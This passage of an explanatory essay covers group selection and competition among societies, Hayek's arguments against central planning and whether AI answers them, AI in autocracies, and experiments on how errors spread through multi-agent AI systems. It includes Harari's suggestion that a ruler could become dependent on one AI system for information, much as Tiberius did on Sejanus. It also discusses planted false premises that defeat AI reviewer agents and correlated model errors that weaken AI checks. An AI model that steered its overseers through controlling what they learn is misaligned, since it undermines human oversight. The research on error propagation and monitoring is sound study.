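Some scientists doubt the whole approach. In an older post, *For the Good of the Species*, Turchin acknowledged that a substantial proportion of evolutionary scientists didn't think group selection was important. Steven Pinker explains most human cooperation by kinship and returned favours. Turchin answers that neither can explain cooperation among huge numbers of strangers. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues that the comparison with organisms fails because societies typically don't reproduce as groups. This is a strong objection to treating a state as a kind of organism, but a weaker one to the simpler claim that some states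 outlast others because of how they are organised.

### What competition selects for

Even if competition does shape societies, it may shape them in ways nobody wants. Assadi notes that early farmers were less well fed and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. But farming was adaptive in Hanson's sense, because the farmers' land supported more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over it.

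In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) describes traps in which everyone gives up something valuable to get ahead and ends up no further ahead. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each could earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so none makes any money. If every farm runs a filter for $300 a month, each earns $700. But a farmer who turns his filter off earns $999 and leaves the others with $699. Each farmer does better with his filter off, whatever the others do, so the farmers keep turning their filters off until they are all earning nothing again.

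Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits and coordination have kept such traps from closing completely, and that new technology will weaken all three. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that he is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are entirely selfish, and that the result would change if they were only 95 per cent selfish. That may be true of farmers who share a lake for a few years, but over many generations the less selfish farms might go bankrupt and leave the lake to the others.

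Real fishers have escaped a similar trap without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one place each day. Assadi cites this as evidence that independent parties can coordinate. But the fishers could watch one another, and overfishing didn't help any of them conquer the rest.

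Bostrom considers a much more extreme form of competition in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines minds that run on computers and can copy themselves quickly. Minds that only work outcompete those that spend time on play, art or friendship. Eventually these working minds might hand over so many tasks to specialised programs that no conscious beings remained, while the economy kept growing.

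A small difference in growth rates is enough if it persists. If the pure workers multiply by 5 per cent a year and the others by 3 per cent, equal starting numbers become about seven to one after a century and 15,000 to one after five centuries. A tax on the workers could close the gap, but only if no untaxed group kept growing faster. Bostrom therefore sees a possible role for a singleton, which could deliberately change which traits help a population grow.

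Hanson and Assadi agree that competition constrains modern societies less than it did their ancestors. Hanson thinks this is why norms are drifting, while Assadi thinks the weaker constraint may be temporary. If fixed resources can yield only so much wealth, population growth could eventually push incomes back to subsistence. Technology has also been changing too fast for selection to settle on the institutions best suited to it, but selection will have time to do so if technological change slows down.

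Assadi gives a way to estimate the least likely that such an outcome could be:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Someone who puts these at 70, 60 and 50 per cent should think there is at least a 21 per cent chance that competition will take the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi doesn't propose any numbers. The formula assumes that competition always decides the future when all three protections are missing, and it leaves out the chance that humanity dies out first.

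### Facts and values

Some of this disagreement is factual. Hanson's first argument is strong if the damage from most ruinous decisions stays within one country's borders, but it fails if nuclear war or engineered disease would spread that damage to everyone. His second argument would look weaker if countries with low fertility noticed the danger and recovered without being replaced. Bostrom's worry would look weaker if minds that enjoy their lives turned out to work as well as minds that don't.

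Other parts of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Hanson argues that people who want to achieve anything through their descendants need a culture that lasts, because maladaptive lineages disappear. That is a good reason to care about survival, but it doesn't show which surviving cultures are worth having. A world of Amish farmers and a world of unconscious programs could both be well adapted. Assadi points out that fitness and moral desirability are different properties, so selection could preserve a lineage while removing everything its founders valued.

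People who fear losing play, art and friendship to competition have a reason to want an authority strong enough to overrule it. But the economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, warns that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even make it more stable. An authority that protected these things would also have to prevent its officials from making staying in power their goal instead.

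## Can AI give a central planner the information it lacked?

Even an authority with honest officials and good goals needs to know a great deal about the places it governs. Suppose it runs ten hospitals in one region and must decide each day in winter where to send spare nurses and new patients. Its records list 20 free beds at one hospital. The nurse in charge there knows that only 14 are usable, because two of her staff are ill and the oxygen supply in one bay is faulty. If the authority sends 20 patients, six won't have a bed.

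The economist Friedrich Hayek gave two arguments that problems like this defeat central planning. AI affects the two arguments differently, though people often treat them as one.

### Knowledge on the spot

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on knowledge of what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place", and this knowledge is scattered among millions of people. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Statistics can't convey such knowledge because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, as in the planner's count of 20 beds. Hayek concluded that planners must find a way to leave decisions that depend on this knowledge to the "man on the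 spot".

That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which prices provide. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. Acemoglu (2023) reads Hayek's argument as a case for decentralisation in general, not only for markets. If that reading is right, a single government could partly meet Hayek's objection to central planning by letting hospitals run their own wards.

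Some local knowledge is also hard to put into words. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is about to get worse before she can explain how she knows. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell".

### Competition as discovery

Hayek's second argument concerns facts that nobody knows yet. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the English translation of a 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) pointed out that holding a contest would be absurd if we knew in advance who would win. He thought that competition between firms is likewise useful because it reveals which products and methods work.

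Suppose one of the ten hospitals wants to treat some pneumonia patients at home, with nurses visiting twice a day. The number of beds this frees will depend on how patients, families and nurses respond, so nobody has that number to report to the planner.

Hayek admitted that his claim is hard to test. If we don't know the facts in advance, we can't count how many of them competition failed to find. He thought we could only check whether societies that rely on competition discover more than others, and he believed that history showed they do. But such societies differ in many other ways, and the same problem arises in comparing Europe with China.

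### Lange's trial and error

These arguments grew out of the socialist calculation debate. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that if the state owns all the factories and machines, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no real prices. Planners then can't tell which of two ways of making something is cheaper.

In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, Lange (1936) replied that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. People would buy consumer goods in an ordinary market, while a Central Planning Board set the prices of machines and materials. The board would raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up.

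In the hospital example, the board might set a charge for borrowing a nurse for one shift. At £400, the hospitals ask to borrow nurses for 120 shifts and offer to lend them for 90. Suppose each £10 increase makes them ask for three fewer shifts and offer two more. The shortage disappears at £460, when requests and offers both equal 102 shifts. The board has found the right charge without learning why any hospital was short of nurses.

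This answers much of Hayek's first argument, but only if the board acts quickly. If it revises the charge once a month, a six-week wave of flu may be almost over before it gets the charge right. The scheme does less to answer the second. In a passage quoted by Langbert, a critic, Lange wrote that managers would follow the board's rules instead of trying to maximise profit. A manager who is rewarded for following rules has little reason to risk treating patients at home.

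No country has adopted Lange's model. Late in life he thought computers had made it easier to defend, and he described the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to help the Soviet government plan its economy. According to Cosmos Institute, the government rejected the network because it would have cost more than a trillion dollars in today's money. The Soviet economy's failure therefore doesn't show whether much better computing could have made planning work.

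### Moving knowledge to the centre

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens the case for local decisions in two ways. It can record and copy much of what only local people used to know, including some skills they can't explain. It can also process far more information in one place than any human manager could.

Their model is about whether local managers or a central headquarters should own the assets the managers use. Suppose each of two hospitals has a manager who can put effort into learning how to run it better. A contract can't specify this effort, so the manager's reward depends on how well she can bargain afterwards. If she owns the hospital, she can run it even without an agreement with headquarters, which strengthens her bargaining position and gives her more reason to learn.

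Suppose first that her knowledge can't be transferred. Even if headquarters owned the building, it couldn't use the building without her. Ownership would therefore give headquarters no extra reason to invest, and she would have less reason to invest. In this case local ownership is better, as Hayek's argument implies.

Now suppose that AI lets headquarters own the knowledge as well as the building. Let λ be the factor by which the return on a manager's effort rises when headquarters directs both hospitals together. Let α be the share of the ordinary return that she could get without headquarters. Central ownership is then better whenever

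λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, joint direction has to raise the return by more than 60 per cent to meet this condition. With N hospitals and a headquarters that can process information about only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For ten hospitals and the same α, the formula shows that central ownership is better if λ exceeds about 2.5 when headquarters can keep track of five hospitals, or about 1.24 when it can keep track of all ten. If joint direction raises the return by 50 per cent (λ = 1.5), the condition holds when headquarters can keep track of nine hospitals but fails when it can keep track of only eight. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may sometimes be better even when the condition fails.

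Retail chains have already centralised many decisions. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers now have over 40 per cent of the market, compared with less than 15 per cent for the top four in the 1970s.

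Most of this happened before modern AI, and mergers and ordinary economies of scale also contributed. Walmart had competitors, too. Customers could shop elsewhere if it stocked the wrong goods, and it could see what other shops were charging. A planner in charge of every shop would lose both sources of information.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction is about AI that can do all the cognitive work people can do. One of their examples of present systems is Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic let a language model make the main decisions for a small shop, and the shop failed to make a profit. The model dates from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about what newer models can do, and even a profit wouldn't have shown that AI could plan an economy.

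They also accept that AI may do badly in rare situations, for which it has few past examples, and that local decisions may be better in turbulent periods. AI should therefore be more reliable for the hospital planner in an ordinary winter than in an epidemic unlike any in the records, when the planner will need help most.

### Could AI strengthen local decision-makers?

AI may also move knowledge from the centre to local managers and small organisations. In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that headquarters often has the knowledge that is hard to transfer. The head office of a café chain understands marketing and supply chains, while local managers may mostly follow a manual. AI could give an independent café owner the same skills, or let a small hospital forecast its own admissions. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with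 AI did as well as teams without it on an innovation task.

This depends on whether AI becomes widely available, which Goldfarb thinks is more likely if several developers compete. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that AI could make decentralisation easier in some cases, but they expect the centre to keep its advantage where decisions depend heavily on one another. For example, decisions at hospitals that share ambulances and specialists are more interdependent than decisions at cafés in different towns. In *AI at Your Side*, Galiani also expects the boundary between central and local decisions to shift case by case.

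Goldfarb also has "quibbles" about using a model of firms to draw conclusions about command economies, and they are justified. Everyone in the model benefits from the same output and disagrees only about how to share it, whereas citizens disagree about what an economy should produce. The model also assumes that the useful knowledge already exists or that somebody will acquire it, so it addresses Hayek's first argument much more directly than his second.

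### Reports that people have reason to distort

Suppose each of the ten hospitals needs 12 extra nurses, and the planner has 100 to share out in proportion to their requests. If all are honest, each gets 10. If one asks for 24, it gets about 18, which is six more than it needs, and the others get about nine each. The others will soon learn to exaggerate too. Once they all ask for 24, each gets 10 again, but the planner can no longer tell from the requests how many nurses each hospital needs.

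AI can make lying harder by comparing requests with admissions, prescriptions and staff rotas. But managers can change what they do to suit the measurement. If the planner rewards full wards, a hospital may keep patients an extra day, and its records will then be accurate but still mislead the planner.

Charging managers for each nurse would discourage them from exaggerating how many they need, as long as they suffered when they overspent. If the government always covered their losses, they could keep asking for too many. Human Progress, a site that advocates free markets, says that formerly socialist countries regained meaningful price signals only after restoring private exchange and budget discipline. A planner could therefore reduce exaggeration by changing incentives, but not through more computing power alone.

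Somebody also has to decide what to record. The faulty oxygen supply was missing from the planner's records because the planner counted only beds. Replying to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig in *Context Engineering*, Walker argues that the hard part is deciding what an AI needs to know. This may get easier as AI improves, since a system that could question staff or examine photographs of the wards might find some of the missing facts itself.

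AI can help a government notice a problem accurately, which is the first step in correcting it, but the government may still fail to act. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a field trial of an AI fraud-detection system. The system identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. But the tax department was slow and inconsistent in acting on the warnings because it had no clear procedure for doing so.

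### Results that nobody has yet

Cosmos Institute bases much of its reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig on Hayek's second argument. Its example is the Walkman, Sony's portable cassette player. Sony's surveys had repeatedly suggested that nobody would want a tape player that couldn't record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. Cosmos Institute argues that more data about what people said they wanted wouldn't have helped, because the product itself created some of the demand.

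The example also complicates the case against central control, since Morita overruled the rest of his company. But he didn't need permission from every electronics company or a national planner, and customers were free to ignore the product.

A planner could use AI to predict, from similar schemes, how well treating patients at home would work. If the prediction was uncertain, the planner could run a trial, as China's government has done with many policies, or let any hospital run a safe trial without asking permission.

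Relying on central advice could also reduce what people learn. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents a model in which people who work on their own problems also add a little to what everyone knows. In the model, AI that gives good personal advice makes this effort less worthwhile, so shared knowledge shrinks. If doctors always followed the planner's instructions on when to send patients home, they would seldom discover a better rule. The model is theoretical, so it doesn't show that this is happening in hospitals.

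Cosmos Institute's argument is strongest against planning a whole economy. A reader replied that it doesn't rule out a much more centralised society than today's. That seems right, because a government could plan hospital beds, electricity and railways centrally while leaving most new products to independent firms.

### Whose needs come first?

Suppose the planner now has accurate information and can pay for ten more beds. It could use them for intensive care, saving four people who would each live about five more years. It could use them for hip replacements, ending months of pain for 60 people. Or it could put them in a remote town, where they would save only two lives but spare hundreds of people a long journey. More data would make these estimates more precise, but wouldn't determine how much pain relief is worth a year of life.

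Hayek argued that an organisation needs a single ranking of goals, whereas a market lets people pursue different goals without agreeing on a ranking. This is an advantage, but people's goals still conflict. If hospitals sold beds to the highest bidder, rich patients' minor complaints could come before poor patients' emergencies. Hayek acknowledged that markets don't always meet the needs most people consider important before less important ones. Many countries limit the role of prices in medicine for this reason.

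Resolving disagreements about priorities doesn't require rival states, because elected politicians can choose a ranking and voters can later make them change it. AI could help by asking millions of people about their priorities. But someone would have to decide how to count the answers, and people might change their minds after seeing what happened.

### Fear and feedback

Dictators have a particular reason to want AI that can plan and monitor. Twentieth-century dictatorships gathered information in one place but couldn't process it well. *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, suggested that AI could turn this concentration into an advantage, because AI works better with large amounts of data.

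Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied to this kind of argument in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). They think autocracies lack honest feedback, and that machine learning could make the problem worse by giving rulers false confidence in bad data. Decisions based on that data then affect what the government records next.

The hospital planner could have the same problem. Suppose 200 people in a district need treatment for a new infection, but doctors record only 40 because they fear being blamed for an outbreak. The AI forecasts 40 patients for the following month, and the planner provides 40 beds. The hospitals can admit only 40 people, so that month's records seem to confirm the forecast.

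A government can avoid some of this by collecting data that don't depend on anyone's honesty. It could measure traces of the infection in sewage, for example, and discover that the doctors' figures were too low. Cameras and satellites can also reveal what officials would rather hide. Fear should therefore distort a government's knowledge of physical facts less than its knowledge of what people think. But a ruler can still ignore accurate information, as Mao did when Peng Dehuai warned him of famine in 1959.

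There is already evidence that AI helps autocrats stay in power. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Suppressing protest is a much narrower achievement than running an economy well, and it may make bad policies harder to correct, because protests are one way a government learns that people are suffering.

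Bullock and colleagues think AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people, could upset the balance between state and society. It could give governments far greater powers of surveillance and control, or give private groups enough power to weaken the state. Both are predictions about systems more capable than those used for facial recognition.

In *Nexus* (2024), Harari puts more weight on what he calls self-correcting mechanisms, the ways an institution finds and admits its own errors. Democracies have elections, independent courts and a free press, and scientists publish evidence against accepted theories. Dictatorships have weak self-correcting mechanisms, and Harari thinks AI could add a new danger, because a dictator who relied on one AI system for information could become dependent on it. The Roman emperor Tiberius came to depend in this way on Sejanus,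 the commander of his guard, for news from Rome, and Sejanus used this to gain power for himself.

No ruler is known to have lost control to an AI system in this way. A cautious ruler might use a second system to check the first, but the second would be little help if it had learned from the same records written by frightened doctors.

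## Do groups of AI agents correct errors better with a central coordinator?

A ruler who uses a second AI system to check the first has to decide how to organise them. The two could work separately, discuss their answers, or report to a third system that makes the final decision. Software developers face the same choice when they assign several AI agents to one task. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, such as searching the web, reading the results and choosing what to search for next. Researchers can test differently organised groups of agents on the same tasks hundreds of times, which nobody can do with governments.

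Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a lone agent with four kinds of group:

- In an independent group, three agents work on the task separately, and a final step joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- In a centralised group, an agent called the orchestrator divides the task among three others, checks their results and combines them.
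- In a decentralised group, three agents hold three rounds of debate and try to agree on an answer.
- In a hybrid group, there is an orchestrator, but the other agents can also exchange some messages directly.

Kim and colleagues chose the agents, wrote their instructions and set their budgets, so even the groups they call decentralised were under centralised control in the political sense. No group could overtake another or attract its members, so the experiment compares different internal checks rather than different numbers of independent powers.

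### When a group does better than one agent

Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations. Each combined a language model, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and either a lone agent or one kind of group. They used six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every group and lone agent had about the same total computation, so a group couldn't score higher just by using more. The table shows the results on five of the benchmarks.

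| Type of task | Lone agent's success rate | Change with an independent group | Change with a centralised group | Change with a decentralised group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Web navigation | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

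The changes are relative to the lone agent. On financial analysis, for instance, centralised groups raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. On the sixth benchmark, where agents do jobs by typing commands into a computer terminal, independent groups did 1.7 per cent better than a lone agent and centralised groups did 19.2 per cent worse.

Financial analysis suits groups of agents because it divides naturally into parts. In one example, one agent studied news and regulation, another read a company's official filings, and a third assessed the effect on its operations. The central coordinator then combined their findings.

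The planning tasks used the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A lone agent built a stone wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe lookup, an inventory check and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed its own agent. The budget was fixed, so every message about dividing up the work left less for doing it. Across all the experiments, a lone agent took about 7 turns per task, a centralised group 28 and a hybrid group 44.

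Neither centralised nor decentralised groups were consistently better. Decentralised groups did better on three of the benchmarks in the table and centralised groups on two. Kim and colleagues report average success rates of 47.7 per cent for decentralised groups, 46.6 for a lone agent, 46.3 for centralised groups, 45.2 for hybrid groups and 37.0 for independent groups. The first four are too close to rank with confidence. Even on web navigation, where agents can usefully search in several directions at once, decentralised groups had an advantage of only about three percentage points.

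The most reliable finding is that groups help less as lone agents improve. When a lone agent succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of tasks, adding agents usually made the results worse. The main experiment used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and weaker models. Today's models are stronger, so grouping them may help less on the same tasks. But when Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on web navigation, the best group beat the lone agent with each model, by 3 to 14 percentage points.

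They also mixed strong and weak models on web navigation. With all three companies' models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did slightly better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. The differences were only two to five percentage points on 100 tasks, so they could be due to chance. Still, the results don't support the idea that a capable enough orchestrator can make up for weak workers.

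### Who does the checking?

Kim and colleagues examined execution traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents wrote and did, to estimate how much each type of group amplified errors. Their estimates were 17.2 times for independent groups, 7.8 for decentralised groups, 5.1 for hybrid groups and 4.4 for centralised groups.

The 17-fold figure for independent groups is trace-level amplification, which estimates how much extra work errors cause as they pass through a group. Task-level amplification is the group's failure rate divided by the lone agent's. It couldn't have reached 17, because a lone agent already failed at more than half of the tasks. Suppose an agent misreads a company's revenue and the group uses the wrong figure in 20 later calculations. The trace will contain a lot of wasted work, but the group can fail at the task only once, and it may not fail at all if an agent corrects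 the figure before the final answer.

At task level, the differences between groups are small. Kim and colleagues put amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates they report imply 1.18 for independent groups, 1.01 for centralised groups and 0.98 for decentralised groups. The trace-level figures are also less informative than they look. Kim and colleagues applied only one figure for each kind of group to all six benchmarks, and it had no clear effect on success once they controlled for other differences between the groups.

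Most of the fall from 17.2 to 4.4 seems to come from checking results, which a group can do with or without a central authority. The centralised groups had an orchestrator that both gave orders and checked results, while the independent groups had neither an orchestrator nor any checking, not even a vote. The decentralised groups had checking but nobody in charge, and they closed about three-quarters of the gap. They also completed slightly more tasks than the centralised groups.

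The orchestrator may have verified work somewhat better than the debating agents did. The rate of logical contradictions was 9.1 per cent in centralised groups, 11.5 per cent in decentralised groups and 16.8 per cent in independent groups. For omitted information, the rates were 8.3, 11.2 and 24.1 per cent. An orchestrator sees every agent's work, so it is well placed to notice when two parts disagree or something is missing. Hybrid groups used both methods but did not gain the advantages of both. Their rate of coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments, was 12.4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent in centralised groups.

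A group whose agents worked separately and then voted would have been a useful comparison, because it would have had a check without discussion. Debate doesn't consistently do better than voting, according to *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026), which points out that communication also links the agents' failures. An agent that reads another agent's answer can correct it, but can also adopt its mistakes.

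### When the coordinator is wrong

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled how a false claim spreads from agent to agent, much as epidemiologists model a disease. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. In the next round the probability is

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))].

The first term covers an agent that already relies on the claim and drops it with probability δ. The second covers an agent that doesn't yet rely on it. The product ∏ runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads, and β is the probability that one message from an agent relying on the claim passes it on.

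Xie and colleagues fitted the model to groups with different shapes. In hub-shaped groups, where one agent exchanges messages with all the others, β was 0.67 and the error eventually reached every agent. In decentralised groups, where everyone reads everyone else's messages, β was only 0.37, but the error still reached 98.2 per cent of agents.

The decentralised groups' lower β didn't protect them from the error, because each agent had more chances to pick it up. If an agent reads messages from three others who all rely on the false claim, and β is 0.37, the probability that it adopts the claim in that round is 1 − 0.63³, or 75 per cent. A worker in a hub-shaped group reads messages only from the hub, so its probability is 67 per cent.

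The estimates of δ are more worrying than those of β. Estimated δ was zero in the hub-shaped groups and 0.025 in the decentralised ones, so agents almost never dropped the error once they had adopted it. An error that starts small will grow if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. For six agents who all read one another's messages, ρ is 5, and for a hub connected to five workers it is about 2.2. With the fitted values, βρ would be 1.85 in the fully connected group and 1.5 in the hub group, far above δ in both cases. Even if each agent in the fully connected group had a 50% chance of dropping the error in each round, the error would spread at first unless β fell below 0.1.

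These results seem to contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that centralised groups contain errors well. The difference depends partly on where the error starts. Xie and colleagues planted the same error in either the hub or a worker, using two common software frameworks for hub-shaped groups. The infection rate was 100 per cent in both frameworks when the error began at the hub, but only 15.9 per cent in one and 9.7 per cent in the other when it began with a worker. A coordinator can stop a worker's mistake from reaching the rest of the group, but no other agent can stop the coordinator's own mistakes from reaching the workers.

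Which effect matters more depends on where errors start. If the framework with the 9.7 per cent rate had one hub and four workers, all five equally likely to make the first error, the average infection rate would be about 28 per cent. If the hub made half of the first errors, the rate would be about 55 per cent. Both are well below the 98.2 per cent in the decentralised groups, though that figure comes from a different experiment. This evidence suggests that a hub is often safer, as long as most errors start with the workers.

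Whether a coordinator helps also depends on the kind of error. Kim and colleagues' orchestrators mostly had to catch errors that arose during the work, such as a contradiction between two agents' results. Xie and colleagues instead put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks they tested, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some groups with an agent assigned to review the work. Comparing one agent's work with another's doesn't help a reviewer if every agent started from the same false premise.

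Correcting an error late also meant undoing more work. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second step of a project, the group had produced the equivalent of 1.0 rounds of work based on the error. By the sixth step it had produced 3.9 rounds, and the later work was so consistent with itself that the true claim seemed not to fit.

How agents are connected explains only part of how a group behaves. *ValueFlow* (2026) studied how a change in the values one agent expresses spreads to others, and tested a simple formula that predicts the spread from which agents can reach which others. The formula's predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.67 when all agents were directly connected, but at −0.23 when all messages passed through a hub. How the central agent combines the messages it receives probably matters as much as its position.

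### The same error everywhere

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared giving an error to one agent with giving the same error to all of them. Their agents answered questions that require combining facts from several documents. They used three of Alibaba's Qwen models and arranged the agents in six ways, including a chain, a hierarchy, a debate, and parallel work followed by a vote.

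An error given to one agent reduced accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The same error given to every agent that received the shared input reduced accuracy by 16 to 27 points. Some of this difference is expected because the shared error affected more agents from the start, but the shared error also removed the agents whose different answers could have exposed it.

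More capable models did not necessarily withstand errors better. The largest of the three had the highest accuracy before the errors were introduced, but still lost 21 to 33 percentage points when every agent received the error. How the agents were arranged made some difference. With the middle-sized model, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 per cent in a fully connected group, but only from 34 to 28 per cent in a group that returned work to earlier agents for revision.

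Correcting a group's errors also requires finding which agent went wrong. The agent whose work has deteriorated most is not always the source, because it may have received bad material from another agent. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent at a time and tested whether two methods could identify it. Choosing the agent whose work had changed most was correct 43 per cent of the time. A method that first allowed for the damage each agent had inherited was correct 77 per cent of the time.

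In groups with some agents disabled, average accuracy was about 17 per cent. Restoring the original instructions of the one agent that the method selected raised it to 31 per cent, almost the 32 per cent of fully working groups. Yu and colleagues could make the comparison because they had a record of the same group working normally. A government investigating a failed policy seldom has a record of what would have happened if one ministry had worked properly.

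### Are several AI models independent checks?

Yu and colleagues deliberately gave every agent the same error. Agents may also share errors without anyone intending it, because many run on the same model or on models with similar training.

Researchers call the extreme case algorithmic monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, define it as a single algorithm making all the decisions in a domain, such as hiring or lending. In the opposite case, algorithmic polyculture, different algorithms make different decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) warned about the dangers of monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*.

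Critics worry that monoculture concentrates errors on the same people. Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects 20 per cent of good applicants. If they all use the same software, every employer will reject the same 20 per cent. If they use ten programs whose errors are independent, all ten will reject only about one good applicant in ten million. In both cases the average good applicant passes eight of the ten screenings, so the total number of errors is the same.

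Sharing one hiring program also makes its errors harder to discover. Xerox showed other companies that they had been wrong about photocopying, but no employer using the shared program will hire the applicants it rejects and show the others that rejecting them was a mistake.

Hedden and Raghavan, however, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of shutting some people out altogether, and they warn against condemning it by a quick analogy with single-crop farming. A shared algorithm may also be more consistent than the human judgement it replaces. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses a model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But a hiring market can work well on average while employers make the same mistake about the same people for years, so this finding doesn't rule out the worry about correction.

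The ten-employer example also assumes that different programs make independent errors. The evidence suggests that language models don't, in which case a polyculture of them offers much less protection than it appears to.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice tests, including one set of 349 models and another of 71, and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two related models from Meta did so 97 per cent of the time. A model from Google and one from the company Writer did so more than 99.8 per cent of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. Pairs of accurate models tended to agree on wrong answers more than pairs of less accurate ones.

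Two models would sometimes choose the same wrong answer even without any shared training. If a question has three wrong options and both models choose among them at random, they will agree a third of the time. They will agree more often if one wrong option is especially plausible, as people might too.

More accurate models can be better checks even if their errors overlap more. Suppose two models each miss 30 per cent of faults, independently of each other. Then 9 per cent of faults will get past both. Now suppose two better models each miss 10 per cent, but one misses 60 per cent of the faults that the other misses. Then 6 per cent will get past both. That is fewer than with the first pair, but six times the 1 per cent that would get past both if their errors were independent, so anyone who assumed independence would be far too confident in the better pair.

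The same problem limits voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions and found that when several got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Fifteen independent voters who were each right 80 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority more than 99 per cent of the time. Shared errors aren't the only reason for the vote's poor result, because weak voters can also make a majority less accurate than the group's best member.

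At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The paper takes this as a sign that the group as a whole knows the answer, which is too generous, because 15 models guessing at random on a test with four options per question would include the right answer 98.7 per cent of the time. Even when one model is right, the group needs some way to recognise the correct answer before it can use it.

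Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the variance formula for averaging several decision-makers, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more could never raise this above 1.3. Three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters, and adding more people could raise this to nearly five.

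The comparison with people is rough, because the human figure comes from other research that used different questions. Forecasting errors can also be correlated even when nobody has made a mistake. If two forecasters both give a 50 per cent chance of heads on every toss of a fair coin, their errors will match perfectly.

Mixing models also did little to help Kim and colleagues' groups. On web navigation, mixed decentralised groups did only 2 percentage points better on average than groups using only the stronger model, and mixed centralised groups did 12.6 points worse. Most of these mixtures combined a strong and a weak model from the same company, so we can't learn much from them about mixing models with very different training.

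New evidence may be a better check than another opinion. The paper on Colombian law recommends grounding answers in sources such as legal texts. When Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents to one well-chosen agent in each group, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points, while the amount of text processed rose by only 16 per cent. Documents can be wrong too, but their errors don't come from the model being checked. FunSearch had an even better check, because separate software could test each program it produced.

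### How far do these results apply to societies?

The findings that don't depend on how a language model works apply most widely. A checker that shares a mistake can't detect it, whether the checker is an AI agent or a newspaper repeating a ministry's case for banning fertiliser. A coordinator whose instructions reach everyone can spread its own errors to everyone. We would expect both findings from the arithmetic of screening, so the experiments mainly add evidence that the problems are large in practice.

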